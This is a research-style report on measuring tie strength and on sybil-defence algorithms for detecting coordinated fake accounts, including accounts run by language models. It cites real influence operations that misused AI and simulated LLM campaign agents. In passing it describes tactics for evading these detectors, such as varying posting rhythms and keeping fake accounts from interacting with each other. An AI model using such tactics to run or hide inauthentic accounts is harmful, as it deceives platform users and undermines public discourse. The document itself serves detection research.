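# Tie strength scores as a way to tell genuine accounts from coordinated fake ones when language models run the accounts

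## What tie strength is and why it is used to look for fake accounts

A tie strength score estimates how close two accounts on a social platform are, based on how often they interact, whether the interaction goes both ways, and how many contacts they share. The idea comes from the sociology of friendship. People who hunt for fake accounts borrowed it because an operator can make an account post anything, but has much less control over whether other people treat that account as a friend. Language models have made convincing posts easy to produce, so detection now depends a good deal on whether friendships are still hard to fake.

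### Influence campaigns and their accounts

Most of the fake accounts discussed here belong to influence operations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, defines an influence operation as an effort to manipulate public discourse in order to deceive people or covertly shift their views, typically while hiding who is behind it. The report gives the example of an actor who creates a hundred accounts that look like ordinary citizens of one country and has them all push the same political view for a week. Real operations can be larger. Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France, which ran about 70 invented news sites, paired them with accounts on X (formerly Twitter), and used more than 250 other X accounts to comment on and spread the output.

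Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines the term more narrowly. False identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition.

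Coordination and inauthenticity can each occur without the other. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, gives the example of teenagers who used TikTok in June 2020 to organise mass ticket reservations for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. This was tactically clever coordination, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on it, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. The survey also distinguishes authenticity from harm. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape surveillance, which made their accounts inauthentic in a sense but hardly malicious, while some hate groups organise under their own names.

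In this report, coordinated inauthentic accounts are accounts that misrepresent who runs them and act together towards a common aim. A genuine account is run by the person or organisation it claims to represent, acting on its own behalf. Genuine accounts can also act together, so a method that detects only coordination will flag fan clubs and protest movements as well as troll farms, and someone will still have to tell them apart.

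### From platform records to ties

Platforms log what accounts do. Mannocci and colleagues break each logged action into a type (a post, a reply, a follow), a target account, a piece of content and a timestamp, though a follow has no content and an ordinary post has no target. An analyst can use the log to draw a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose edges are relations between two accounts. An edge may have a direction, as a follow does, or none, as in a mutual friendship, and it can carry a weight such as the number of replies. An edge between a fake account and a genuine one is called an attack edge, even if nothing hostile passes along it. Computer security researchers, who did much of the early work on such graphs, call fake identities sybils when one operator controls many of them.

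*Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) argues for using the graph because a fake account controls its own profile and posts but has little control over its place among genuine accounts. This argument fits friendships, where a fake account can send a request but the other account decides whether to accept it. On platforms where anyone may follow or reply to anyone, a fake account can create as many outgoing edges as it likes, but it cannot create the edges that come back on its own. On such platforms, the argument depends on reciprocity, the degree to which interaction from one account to another is returned.

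Nearly everyone who measures tie strength starts from the definition in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973). Granovetter described the strength of a tie between two people as a combination, probably linear, of the time they give it, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (meaning mutual confiding) and the services they do each other. He left it to later studies to decide how to measure and weight these components. He also assumed, for simplicity, that ties are positive and symmetric. Neither assumption is safe online, because a count of interactions includes insults as well as friendly messages, and a fan may write to a celebrity every day for years without an answer.

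Platforms record time better than Granovetter's other components of tie strength, because they can count interactions and log when each one happened. They record services fairly well, as the replies, likes and reposts that accounts give each other. Confiding happens largely in private messages, which the platform holds but outside researchers rarely see. Emotional intensity appears almost only in wording, which a language model can produce on demand. A score built from public data therefore mostly measures frequency and reciprocity, and the formulas differ in how they combine the two.

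Granovetter proposed that the stronger the tie between A and B, the larger the share of people with ties to either who have ties to both. This share is called contact overlap. His main reason was the time people spend together. If A spends 60% of the time with B and 40% with C, and the two are independent, then all three are together 24% of the time, and B and C will probably get to know each other. He added that strong ties tend to join similar people, so B and C are likely to get on, and that disliking a good friend's good friend is a strain.

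On this view, contact overlap accompanies tie strength but is not part of it. *Tie Strength*, a chapter in an online textbook on networks, warns against this confusion, noting that people who have a lot in common typically have strong ties but that similarity is not itself a kind of strength. Confusing the two may do little harm with ordinary users, but it could do a lot with fake accounts, because an operator can have fifty accounts follow the same two hundred people in an afternoon. Those accounts will have nearly complete contact overlap without any relationship behind it.

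### Interaction ties and co-action ties

So far "tie" has meant an interaction tie, which links two accounts that have dealt with each other directly, for example by replying, mentioning or reposting. Much of the research on coordinated campaigns instead uses "edge" to mean a co-action tie, which links two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same post, whether or not they ever interacted.

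One event can produce both interactions and co-action ties. If 50 accounts repost the same post, the log records 50 interactions, each between a reposter and the author. The reposts also create 1,225 co-action ties, one for every pair of reposters, though most of those pairs may never have heard of each other.

*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) shows how researchers build a network of this second sort. They divide a campaign into time windows, whose length they vary from ten seconds to a day. Two accounts get an edge if both reposted the same post within a window, and the edge's weight is the number of different posts for which this is true. *Setting the clock* states that these edges represent similar behaviour, not social ties or direct interaction. The length of the window strongly affects which accounts are linked. A ten-second window picks out accounts that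 act almost simultaneously but misses partners that work more slowly. A day-long window also links strangers who each came across the same popular post, so some methods give popular posts less weight. A more principled remedy is a null model, which calculates how much similarity would arise by chance given how active the accounts are, though Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field still lacks well-defined ones.

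A graph of co-action ties is usually called a "coordination network", which can be misread as showing that the accounts talk to one another. The term "co-reply" is even easier to misread this way, but it only means that two accounts replied to the same post. Most published coordination networks use a single type of co-action, most often the shared repost. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) criticises treating each type separately because this misses the interplay between them.

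Co-action ties link accounts that do the same things, while tie strength scores how much two accounts interact, using frequency, reciprocity and contact overlap. Two accounts can repost the same forty posts and never exchange a word, and two old friends can talk every day without ever sharing the same link. Catching a campaign through co-action ties therefore doesn't show that a tie strength score would have caught it too. If a tie strength score misses a campaign, the co-action ties may still show signs of coordination.

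### Two opposite readings of a score

A fake account may be detectable because its ties to genuine users are weak or because its ties to the accounts it coordinates with are far too strong. Detectors exist for both signs, so some treat a low tie strength score as suspicious and others a high one.

Both readings rest on an assumption that Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan call homophily. Genuine accounts connect mostly with each other, and fake accounts end up clustered together because other people often reject their approaches. If so, ties along the attack edges, which link fake accounts to genuine ones, should be weak and seldom reciprocated, while ties inside the fake group should be dense. To avoid detection, some operators have their accounts refuse connections with one another, and some try to befriend as many genuine users as possible. The first tactic defeats a search for tight groups,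 and the second, when real people respond, defeats a search for weak ties to them. An operator who wants to evade both searches can't use the easy method of having fake accounts boost each other's apparent popularity, and has to get real people to engage with them instead.

A high tie strength score does not by itself show that an account is genuine. A retired teacher who writes to her sister every day has a frequent, mutual tie with many shared contacts. Two accounts in the same troll farm that reply to each other on a schedule also have such a tie, and the scores could be identical. The cases differ in whether the account at the other end of the tie is genuine, and a detector can use that difference only if it already has some accounts that are trusted to be genuine or known to be fake.

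The readings also require different data. To tell whether genuine users respond to an account, we need data on interaction ties and accepted friendships, because co-action ties can't show this, however many there are. Suspicious closeness between partners may show up in both kinds of tie or in only one.

### Three degrees of model use

A model-run account is one where a language model writes the posts and sometimes also chooses the actions. The term covers arrangements that should affect tie strength quite differently.

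In the lightest use of a language model, the model only writes the text. The operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company used Claude to write news articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant for each national audience, and the network's accounts on X then spread the links. People or simple scripts can still decide who replies to whom, and when. A tie strength score ignores wording, so the model's writing can change the score only indirectly, if genuine users reply more readily to a fluent account than to a clumsy one.

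A language model may also choose what the fake accounts do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence operation in which Claude decided when the fake accounts would comment on, like or re-share posts by authentic users. Interaction ties are measured from actions like these. A model that chooses when to act could in principle build up a slow, irregular history of mutual interaction, which a crude script does not.

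In the most autonomous case, a group of agents coordinates itself. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, and need little human oversight. They point out that detection generally depends on activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent, and they argue that agents can evade older detectors, which flag synchrony, by varying their posting rhythms. Their argument covers co-action ties but not how the agents would interact with one another.

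*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing simulator of a platform like X to study how language model agents coordinate. Ten campaign agents share the platform with forty agents that play ordinary users, and each agent chooses whether to post, comment, re-share or follow. In the first version, the campaign agents know only their common goal of promoting a candidate and a hashtag. In another, they also know who their teammates are. In the most organised version, they meet privately every five rounds to review the campaign's progress and propose tactics, which a separate agent condenses into a ranked list. No human tells the campaign agents how to coordinate in any of the three versions, so any ties between them result from their own choices.

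A result for one degree of model use does not automatically apply to the next. If tie strength detects accounts that post model-written text on a schedule set by a person, the detection may depend on that schedule.

### How to judge a detector

Most tests of these scores report one or more of three measures. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, and it falls as fakes become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags.

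An AUC can also fall well below 0.5, which means that tie strength does separate the two groups, but the detector rates genuine accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. This would happen if the detector treated weak ties as the warning sign and the fake accounts had strong ties because they constantly replied to one another.

All of these measures depend on knowing which accounts were fake, and that knowledge is often rough. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan mention work that counted accounts deleted after a certain period as fake and the rest as genuine, although real people close their accounts and a good fake can last for years. Platforms also disagree with each other. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit reviewed it and did not treat it as a breach of its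 rules.

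## How tie strength is calculated and checked against real relationships

Early studies often used a single proxy for tie strength. Gilbert and Karahalios list four such proxies in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009): whether communication goes both ways, whether two people have at least one mutual friend, how recently they were in touch, and how often they interact. A fuller score combines several of these and is simple enough to calculate by hand.

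### Counting interactions

The analyst chooses a period from the interaction log and counts how often account A replied to, mentioned, reposted or otherwise interacted with account B. The analyst counts B's actions towards A separately. If all types of interaction count equally, A's total, w_AB, is the sum of A's counts. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies each count by a weight for its type before adding. B's total, w_BA, is calculated the same way.

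Weighting some interactions more than others makes sense because people don't spend the same effort on everyone. *With whom do you feel most intimate?*, a study of Facebook friendships, cites earlier research in which people commented on and chatted with those close to them, but kept up with more distant friends just by looking at the news feed. Analysts either pick how many likes a reply should be worth or estimate it from data.

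Old interactions usually count for less. A crude method is to ignore everything older than a cut-off, such as six months. A smoother method is to choose a half-life h and count an interaction that is d days old as 2^(−d/h). With a half-life of 90 days, a reply from today counts as 1, one from 90 days ago as 0.5, and one from a year ago as about 0.06.

Gilbert and Karahalios fitted a model to Facebook friendships and found that the number of days since the last communication had the largest coefficient of any predictor. They explain that the coefficient is so large because some friends had never communicated on Facebook, and they had entered those pairs as extreme values. Their result therefore shows that some contact is very different from none, but it is weaker evidence for discounting older contact, such as counting a reply from March for less than a reply from June.

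Discounting older interactions also underrates some real friendships. Gilbert and Karahalios point out elsewhere that we write intensely to colleagues we aren't close to, and feel close to childhood friends we have lost touch with. A short half-life scores these old friends like strangers. It also discards the years of history that long-standing genuine accounts have and new fake ones lack. Two accounts that an operator created a fortnight ago and set talking to each other would outscore a ten-year friendship going through a quiet spell.

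Raw counts also depend on how active an account is. Twelve replies to one person mean more from someone who writes thirty a year than from someone who writes three thousand. Dividing w_AB by the total A sent to everyone gives B's share of A's attention. Most people divide their attention very unevenly. *Understanding tie strength in social networks using a local “bow tie” framework* describes the usual pattern as a few close friends or relatives, a larger group contacted less often, and many casual acquaintances.

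### Reciprocity and contact overlap

Reciprocity is the smaller of the two totals divided by the larger:

min(w_AB, w_BA) / max(w_AB, w_BA)

The ratio equals 1 when both sides contribute equally and 0 when one of them never answers. If neither has ever contacted the other, the ratio is undefined and the analyst has to assign a value; 0 is a sensible choice. The ratio ignores volume, so one reply each way gives the same 1 as a hundred each way, which makes it of little use for pairs who have hardly interacted.

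In *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks* (2007), Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues used a cruder test on phone records. They linked two people only if each had called the other at least once, and measured the strength of the tie by the total length of their calls. This removed many one-way calls, most of them single events that probably reached people the caller did not know.

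The same study gives an exact formula for contact overlap. If A has k_A contacts, B has k_B, and n of these are shared, then

overlap = n / ((k_A − 1) + (k_B − 1) − n)

Each "minus 1" removes A and B from each other's contact lists, since their own tie shouldn't count as something they have in common. Subtracting n, the number of shared contacts, keeps those contacts from being counted twice. If A has 30 contacts and B has 26, and they share 6, the bottom of the fraction is 29 + 25 − 6 = 48 and the overlap is 6/48, or 0.125. The analyst must still decide which accounts count as contacts. When there are fake accounts, it is safer to count only accounts that follow A back or have replied to A.

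This formula counts all shared contacts equally, though some are much stronger evidence of a relationship than others. Two strangers may both follow a pop star with a million followers, but two people who both know a woman with only five contacts have quite likely met. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar proposed a measure in 2003 that accounts for this by adding 1/log(k_Z) for each shared contact Z, where k_Z is the number of contacts Z has. With natural logarithms, the woman adds 0.62 and the pop star 0.07, so she counts nearly nine times as much.

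The Adamic–Adar measure helps only partly against fake accounts that follow the same celebrities. Because logarithms grow slowly, 200 shared celebrities with a million followers each still add up to about 14.5, as much as 23 shared contacts like the woman. The measure can even make the problem worse if the contacts that two campaign accounts share are also campaign accounts. Few people outside the campaign deal with those accounts, so they count as rare contacts and get extra weight.

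### Three pairs compared

In an invented example, all the interactions are recent replies and each counts as 1. A simple score with fixed weights is the average of three numbers: the pair's total replies divided by the total for the busiest pair (here 39), their reciprocity, and their contact overlap.

| Pair | Replies each way | Reciprocity | Shared contacts | Contact overlap | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
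| Two friends | 12 and 9 | 0.75 | 6 of 48 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| Two campaign accounts | 20 and 19 | 0.95 | 14 of 21 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| A campaign account and a genuine user | 20 and 1 | 0.05 | 1 of 47 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The campaign accounts look like the closest pair by a wide margin. They lead on frequency, reciprocity and overlap, so they stay on top under any set of positive weights. Using the Adamic–Adar measure doesn't fix this either. If each of the campaign pair's 14 shared contacts has 20 contacts, and each of the friends' 6 has 150, the campaign pair scores 4.7 and the friends score 1.2.

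The two friends exchanged 21 replies, and so did the genuine user and the campaign account that pestered that user, so frequency alone can't tell the pairs apart. Reciprocity easily can, because it is 0.75 for the friends and 0.05 for the other pair. The rule that Onnela and colleagues applied to phone calls would have kept the lopsided pair, because it requires only one contact in each direction and the user answered once.

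An analyst would pick out the lopsided pair when looking for weak ties to genuine users, and the two campaign accounts when looking for overly close ties.

### Fitting the weights to what people report

The three parts don't need equal weights. A researcher can ask people how close they are to particular friends, then look for the weights that best reproduce their answers.

In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013) compared Facebook activity with real-life friendships. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements on the site, asked each to name their closest friends in real life, and kept the first name given, which produced 789 pairs of closest friends. For comparison, they also paired each respondent with another Facebook friend chosen at random. Over six months, respondents made an average of 37.5 comments on their closest friend's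 posts and 2.0 on the random friend's. They sent an average of 27.4 private messages to the closest friend and 0.6 to the random friend.

A fitted logistic regression calculates tie strength by multiplying each count by a weight, adding the results to a starting value of −1.873, and converting the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each post on the friend's wall adds 0.360 to the total, each private message 0.111 and each comment 0.039. Being the same gender adds 0.818. Two people of the same gender and age with no recorded interaction get a probability of 0.26. Ten comments, five messages and two wall posts raise it to 0.65.

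Each of these weights measures what an action adds to the model once the other actions are included, not the action's value on its own. Likes got a weight slightly below zero, although people liked their closest friend's posts far more often than the other friend's. People who like someone's posts also tend to comment on them, so likes add almost nothing once comments are in the model. On a platform where people comment less, the weights could be quite different.

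The model classified 84% of pairs correctly, with an AUC of 0.92 for ranking closest friends above the comparison pairs. An unweighted sum of eight types of interaction did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.90. Jones and colleagues also report that Kahanda and Neville had reached 0.87 with Facebook users at Purdue University, who had picked their "top friends" in an application.

These results came from equal numbers of closest friends and others, although people have far more of the others. The model recognised 582 of the 789 closest friends and wrongly classed 47 of the 789 others as closest friends. At the same error rate, it would also give that label to about nine others for someone with 150 Facebook friends. Some of the nine would no doubt be good friends, since the comparison friend could be anyone except the first one named. Jones and colleagues also couldn't match the named friend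 to a Facebook account for 736 of the 1,656 people who started the survey, because of misspellings, missing surnames and friends who weren't on Facebook.

A more serious limitation for detecting fakes is that the model counts interactions in only one direction, from the respondent to the friend. Apart from photos in which both appear, it uses nothing the friend did in return. It also leaves out contact overlap. The AUC of 0.92 therefore supports counting interactions but doesn't test reciprocity or overlap. This may do no harm among ordinary people, since few of them write dozens of messages to someone who isn't a friend, but a campaign account does. With these weights, twenty wall posts from such an account to a stranger would give a probability above 0.99 that the two were closest friends.

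### Where a fitted model goes wrong

Gilbert and Karahalios had worked with fewer people but asked them much more. They brought 35 Facebook users into their lab, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, and had them rate as many randomly selected friends as they could in half an hour. For each friend, participants used sliders to answer five questions, including how strong the relationship was and how they would feel about asking for a loan of $100 or more. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings, which covered 2,184 friendships, from more than 70 Facebook variables.

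In addition to a weighted sum, their model includes the estimated strength of a person's ties to the friends they share with the person being rated, on the grounds that someone who knows your mother and brother is different from someone who knows your business acquaintances. Each estimate therefore depends on others, so they started every tie at zero and recalculated until the numbers settled, which took nine rounds.

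The model's estimates of relationship strength were off by 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When friendships were divided into strong and weak at the average rating, the model classified 87.2% of them correctly. Gilbert and Karahalios did not set aside any friendships for testing, arguing that such a constrained model didn't need it. Without that check, I think the accuracy on new friendships could be a few percentage points lower.

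The weights came from the same friendships they were then used to predict, so a fresh sample would probably have given a somewhat lower figure.

The researchers then interviewed participants about ten of the model's largest errors. One participant had rated a friend at 0, while the model estimated 0.44. The two had gone to the same high school and had a few dozen friends in common, but the participant barely knew him and couldn't say why this friend had sent the friend request. His membership in a group of fairly close friends had raised the model's estimate. A fake account accepted by a circle of real friends could get too high a score for the same reason.

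Another participant rated a friend at 0.96, but the model estimated 0.47 because the two talked by phone, email and instant messaging and hardly ever on Facebook. A third rated a former neighbour at 0.8, and the model estimated 0.28. The neighbour had been using an account in her three-year-old son's name to write to the participant.

The son's account is the closest example of an inauthentic account in any of these interviews, and there was a real friendship behind it. Otherwise the surveys sampled genuine users and asked about people they knew, so they validate the scores as measures of closeness but not as tests of authenticity. Forty replies are good evidence of friendship between people who write to each other because they want to, but no survey has established what they indicate when an operator has paid someone, or set up a language model, to write them.

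Burke and Kraut (2014) studied how closeness changes over time by combining Facebook's server logs with repeated surveys of 3,649 users, who reported on 26,134 friends. People who communicated more on the site came to feel closer, even after controlling for their contact in person, by phone and by email. Reading a friend's status updates and looking at their photos was also associated with growing closeness. One person can therefore come to feel closer to another without any public interaction to count.

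### Testing contact overlap on phone calls

The evidence for contact overlap comes from call records rather than people's own reports. Onnela and colleagues analyzed 18 weeks of mobile phone calls among about a fifth of one country's population, a network of 4.6 million people and 7 million ties. For about 95% of ties, people who spent longer on the phone with each other also had more contacts in common. This relationship disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the call durations among the same ties, so it wasn't a by-product of the network's shape. *Analysis of a large-scale weighted network of one-to-one human communication* reports almost the same trend for the number of calls as for their length.

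This confirms Granovetter's prediction on a very large scale, but it compares one part of the call record with another and doesn't measure how close any two callers felt. Phone calls are also a favourable case. There was no directory of mobile numbers, so people mostly gave theirs to those they trusted, whereas anyone on X can reply to a stranger.

The pattern also doesn't expose the campaign pair in the table. Those two accounts interact a lot and share many contacts, as Granovetter would expect of close friends. The lopsided pair fits the pattern too, with little exchange and little overlap, but so do many ordinary acquaintances. Onnela and colleagues found that such weak ties hold the network together. It fell apart once they had removed about 80% of ties, starting with the weakest, but only shrank gradually when they started with the strongest. A detector that treated every weak tie as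 suspicious would flag the links that connect one circle of friends to another.

### A score in use on a platform

Platforms calculate tie strength scores mainly to decide what to show people. In 2023, Twitter said that about half of the posts in its For You feed came from accounts the reader followed. It said the most important component in ranking those posts was Real Graph, a model that predicts how likely two users are to engage with each other. Twitter included more posts from authors who had higher Real Graph scores with the reader.

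Real Graph predicts behaviour, so its scores reflect closeness only to the extent that close people engage more. Twitter could check the predictions against what users did next, without a survey. But it is also easy to predict that a fan who likes everything a singer posts will keep doing so, or that a man who argues with the same politician every morning will argue with him again. A high Real Graph score is therefore weaker evidence of friendship than a high score from a model fitted to people's own ratings of their relationships.

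Twitter released code along with its description, but according to CSMaP (2023), a research centre at New York University, the code lacked key parameters, feature sets, model weights and the data. An accompanying file gave some idea of what Twitter valued at a later stage of ranking. A repost counted as much as 2 likes, a reply as much as 54, and a reply that the author answered as much as 150. Twitter multiplied the predicted chance of each action by these numbers, so they are not tie strength weights, but they show that the platform valued two-way exchanges very highly.

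X has since replaced this system. It released the new code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). X (2026) states in its notes to an updated version that May that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok now uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the chance that they will take each of 15 actions on a post, from liking it to reporting it. X adds up these predictions, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative ones for blocks, mutes and reports. X does not mention Real Graph in the notes. Past interactions between two accounts can still affect the result, but only within the network, so nobody can read their effect as a separate number.

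Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that X brought back explicit reciprocity in July, when it began to boost posts between accounts that follow each other. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, explained that data on mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm and that friends had appeared less in people's replies as a result. The May notes had already listed "mutual follow scores" among the data the system attaches to posts, so presumably the scores existed then but had little effect on the ranking. The change also gives campaign operators another reason to seek follows from genuine users, since each follow back now brings more visibility.

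### What outsiders cannot observe

Replies, reposts and quotes on public accounts are open to anyone who can collect them. X's list of predicted actions also includes clicks on a post, profile visits, opened photos and time spent looking, which outsiders can't trace to a user. These records would show the one-sided reading that Burke and Kraut linked to closeness.

Private messages are also hidden, but public posts may measure closeness about as well. Jones and colleagues tested wall posts and private messages separately and got AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81, although they had expected private messages to do better. It is unknown whether this holds for campaign accounts, whose operators may have no reason to send private messages between accounts they run themselves.

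Missing signs of rejection is probably a greater loss for outsiders. When a user mutes or blocks a campaign account, the platform has a clear record of it, but an outsider may see only a lack of interaction. Gilbert and Karahalios couldn't see who had sent each friend request, and thought such "behind-the-scenes" data could improve their model. The participant who barely knew his high-school contact remembered that the contact had sent the request. A platform also has a record of which requests people turned down.

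Outsiders can't tell whether a user ignored a reply or never saw it. In the lopsided pair, the genuine user answered one of twenty replies, so the reciprocity in public data is 0.05. She may have seen all twenty and ignored nineteen, or X may have shown her only two, in which case she answered half of what she saw. X can tell these cases apart because it keeps a record of what it has served to each user.

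## The theory of why fake accounts should lack strong ties to genuine users

Two campaign accounts can outscore two real friends on frequency, reciprocity and contact overlap, so a formula that scores one pair at a time won't expose them. Computer security researchers instead scored an account on how well its ties connect it to people the platform already knows to be genuine. They argued that fake accounts should lack strong ties to genuine users because a genuine user has to agree to the tie.

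### What an operator cannot create alone

An operator can easily open many fake accounts and have them befriend and praise each other. Yu (2008) warns in *SybilGuard* that fakes can vouch for each other, and that a clean record proves little because a fake can behave well at first and attack later.

An attack edge, which links a fake account to a genuine one, needs the genuine user's cooperation. The number of attack edges therefore depends on how many genuine users the operator can win over, not on how many accounts the operator opens. An operator with ten attack edges who creates another million fake accounts still has only those ten links to the genuine part of the network. Detectors look for large groups of accounts connected to the rest of the network by very few links.

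*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues) assumes that fake accounts have few connections to real users, known as attack edges, because mutual relationships are hard to win and keep up. SybilRank, its detection method, is designed for large attacks, in which operators spend too little on each fake for it to befriend many real users. Attack edges have never been impossible to get, however. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues) cites an underground market where $26 or less bought a fake account connections to 1,000 users.

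Yu, Gibbons and colleagues make a stronger assumption in *SybilLimit*, that a tie in their network stands for real-world trust between two people. They contrast this with the weaker trust in networks built from past interactions. A public reply on X is the weaker kind of tie, so their guarantee doesn't carry over to reply data without further argument.

### Passing trust along ties

SybilRank starts from a few accounts that the platform's staff have checked by hand, and divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them. At each step, every account passes all its trust to its contacts and receives whatever they pass to it. If the ties have weights, each contact's share is proportional to the weight of the tie:

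T_k(v) = Σ T_(k−1)(u) × w(u,v) / W(u)

Here T_k(v) is the trust that account v holds after k steps, w(u,v) is the weight of the tie between u and v, and W(u) is the total weight of u's ties. The sum runs over all of v's contacts. In an unweighted graph every w is 1, so W(u) is the number of ties u has. The procedure is equivalent to a random walk, in which an account's share of the trust is the chance that someone who starts at a trusted account and follows ties at random will be at that account after k steps.

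The platform stops after roughly log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, and divides each account's trust by the total weight of its ties so that a fake cannot rank high merely because it has many ties. It must stop early because trust would otherwise spread until every account held an amount proportional to its total tie weight, and all accounts would score the same after the division. In an example with nine accounts, Cao and colleagues show that each genuine account had more trust per tie than any fake after four steps, but the difference had disappeared after more than fifty.

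A smaller network shows the arithmetic. Genuine accounts A, B and C are all tied to each other, as are fake accounts F, G and H. The only attack edge joins C to F. A is the trusted account and starts with 72 units.

In the first step, A gives 36 units each to B and C. In the second, B splits its 36 between A and C, while C splits its 36 between A, B and F. That leaves A with 30, B with 12, C with 18 and F with 12. After a third step, the genuine accounts A, B and C hold 12, 21 and 25 units, and the fakes hold 6, 4 and 4. Dividing each account's units by its number of ties gives every fake a score of 2. The lowest genuine score is A's 6.

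### The same network weighted by returned replies

Now suppose a tie's weight is the smaller of the two accounts' reply counts to each other, divided by ten and capped at 1. The genuine friends have all answered each other at least ten times, so their ties weigh 1. The fakes reply to each other on a schedule, so their ties also weigh 1. F has written to C twenty times and C has answered once, so the attack edge weighs 0.1. C's ties now weigh 2.1 in total, and F gets about 5% of what C passes on, down from a third.

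| Account | Trust, unweighted | Trust per tie | Trust, weighted | Trust per unit of tie weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (genuine, trusted) | 12 | 6.0 | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| B (genuine) | 21 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 13.1 |
| C (genuine) | 25 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| F (fake) | 6 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| G (fake) | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| H (fake) | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The lowest genuine score was three times the fakes' score in the unweighted network. It is now 21 times as high.

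The fakes' frequent replies to each other bring in no trust from outside, and they lower the fakes' scores because they add to the total tie weight that each account's trust is divided by in the final step. If F, G and H almost stopped replying to each other, so that each of their ties weighed 0.1, F's score would rise from 0.4 to about 2.1. This calculation uses a rule from Boshmaf and colleagues that gives an account whose ties weigh less than 1 in total a tie to itself that makes up the difference. An operator who faces this detector should therefore keep the fakes quiet with each other, even though more replies would raise a pair's own tie strength score.

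Several researchers have proposed weights or filters of this kind. Cao and colleagues suggest running SybilRank on strong ties only, such as those between Google+ users who had placed each other in a close circle. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, cite studies in which people accepted friend requests from anyone but exchanged messages with only a limited group, so activity data could help filter out ties to fakes. Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim, in *Keep your friends close*, criticise earlier defences for ignoring how trust varies from one pair of accounts to another.

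Boshmaf and colleagues built a weighted version of SybilRank, called Íntegro, but took the weights from a classifier trained to predict which genuine users accept fakes' requests. The classifier uses features such as the number of friends and photos a user has. A tie's weight is 2(1 − p), capped at 1, where p is the higher of the two accounts' predicted chances of accepting a fake's request. Ties between accounts that both have a p below 0.5 therefore keep the full weight of 1. If a user has a p of 0.95, each of their ties has a weight of 0.1, the same as the attack edge above.

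The argument for predicting victims is that an operator can't control how genuine users behave. Weights based on interaction are easier to manipulate, since the operator writes one side of the conversation. If only replies from the genuine user count, the weight depends on whether that user chooses to respond, though the operator can still try to influence that choice.

Weighting also makes it harder for trust to reach everyone. Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks with high trust contain more close-knit communities, so a walk needs more steps to cross such a network. Reply data would probably have the same problem, because people send most of their replies to a few friends, and trust could circulate among them for a long time before it reached a genuine user elsewhere.

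### How many fakes each attack edge lets in

SybilGuard, the first of these defences, compares routes through the network instead of passing trust between accounts. Each account sends out a route, and a genuine account accepts a newcomer if their two routes cross. Accounts forward routes by a fixed table, so routes that arrive from the same neighbour always leave towards the same next one. Two routes that follow the same tie in the same direction therefore stay merged from then on.

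Fakes can start any number of routes, but all the routes that cross one attack edge follow the same path into the genuine region. These routes differ only in how far they get along that path, and each has room for one identity, so one attack edge can admit about as many fakes as a route has steps. With n genuine accounts, routes have to be roughly √n log n steps long, or two genuine users' routes might never meet. In a synthetic network of a million genuine accounts, the limit was nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

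SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones of about log n steps, and compares only the last tie of each. This cuts the bound from about √n log n fakes per attack edge to about log n. In the same million-account network, it accepted around 10 per attack edge. Yu and colleagues calculate that, for the fakes to outnumber the genuine accounts, an operator would need 500 attack edges against SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit. SybilGuard also loses its guarantee above roughly 15,000 attack edges. They proved that no defence based on how quickly random walks spread can push the number of fakes per attack edge towards zero as the network grows, so SybilLimit is within a factor of log n of the best possible.

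SybilRank ranks accounts and leaves the decision to staff. If an operator places g attack edges at random, the number of fakes that rank above genuine accounts grows no faster than g log n. Trust reaches the fakes only through the attack edges, and too little crosses in a short walk for more fakes than that to match genuine accounts in trust per tie. Boshmaf and colleagues proved a version of this bound that uses the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number. Their proof doesn't seem to depend on where the weights come from, so it should also hold for weights based on returned replies, provided the genuine accounts stay well connected after the weighting.

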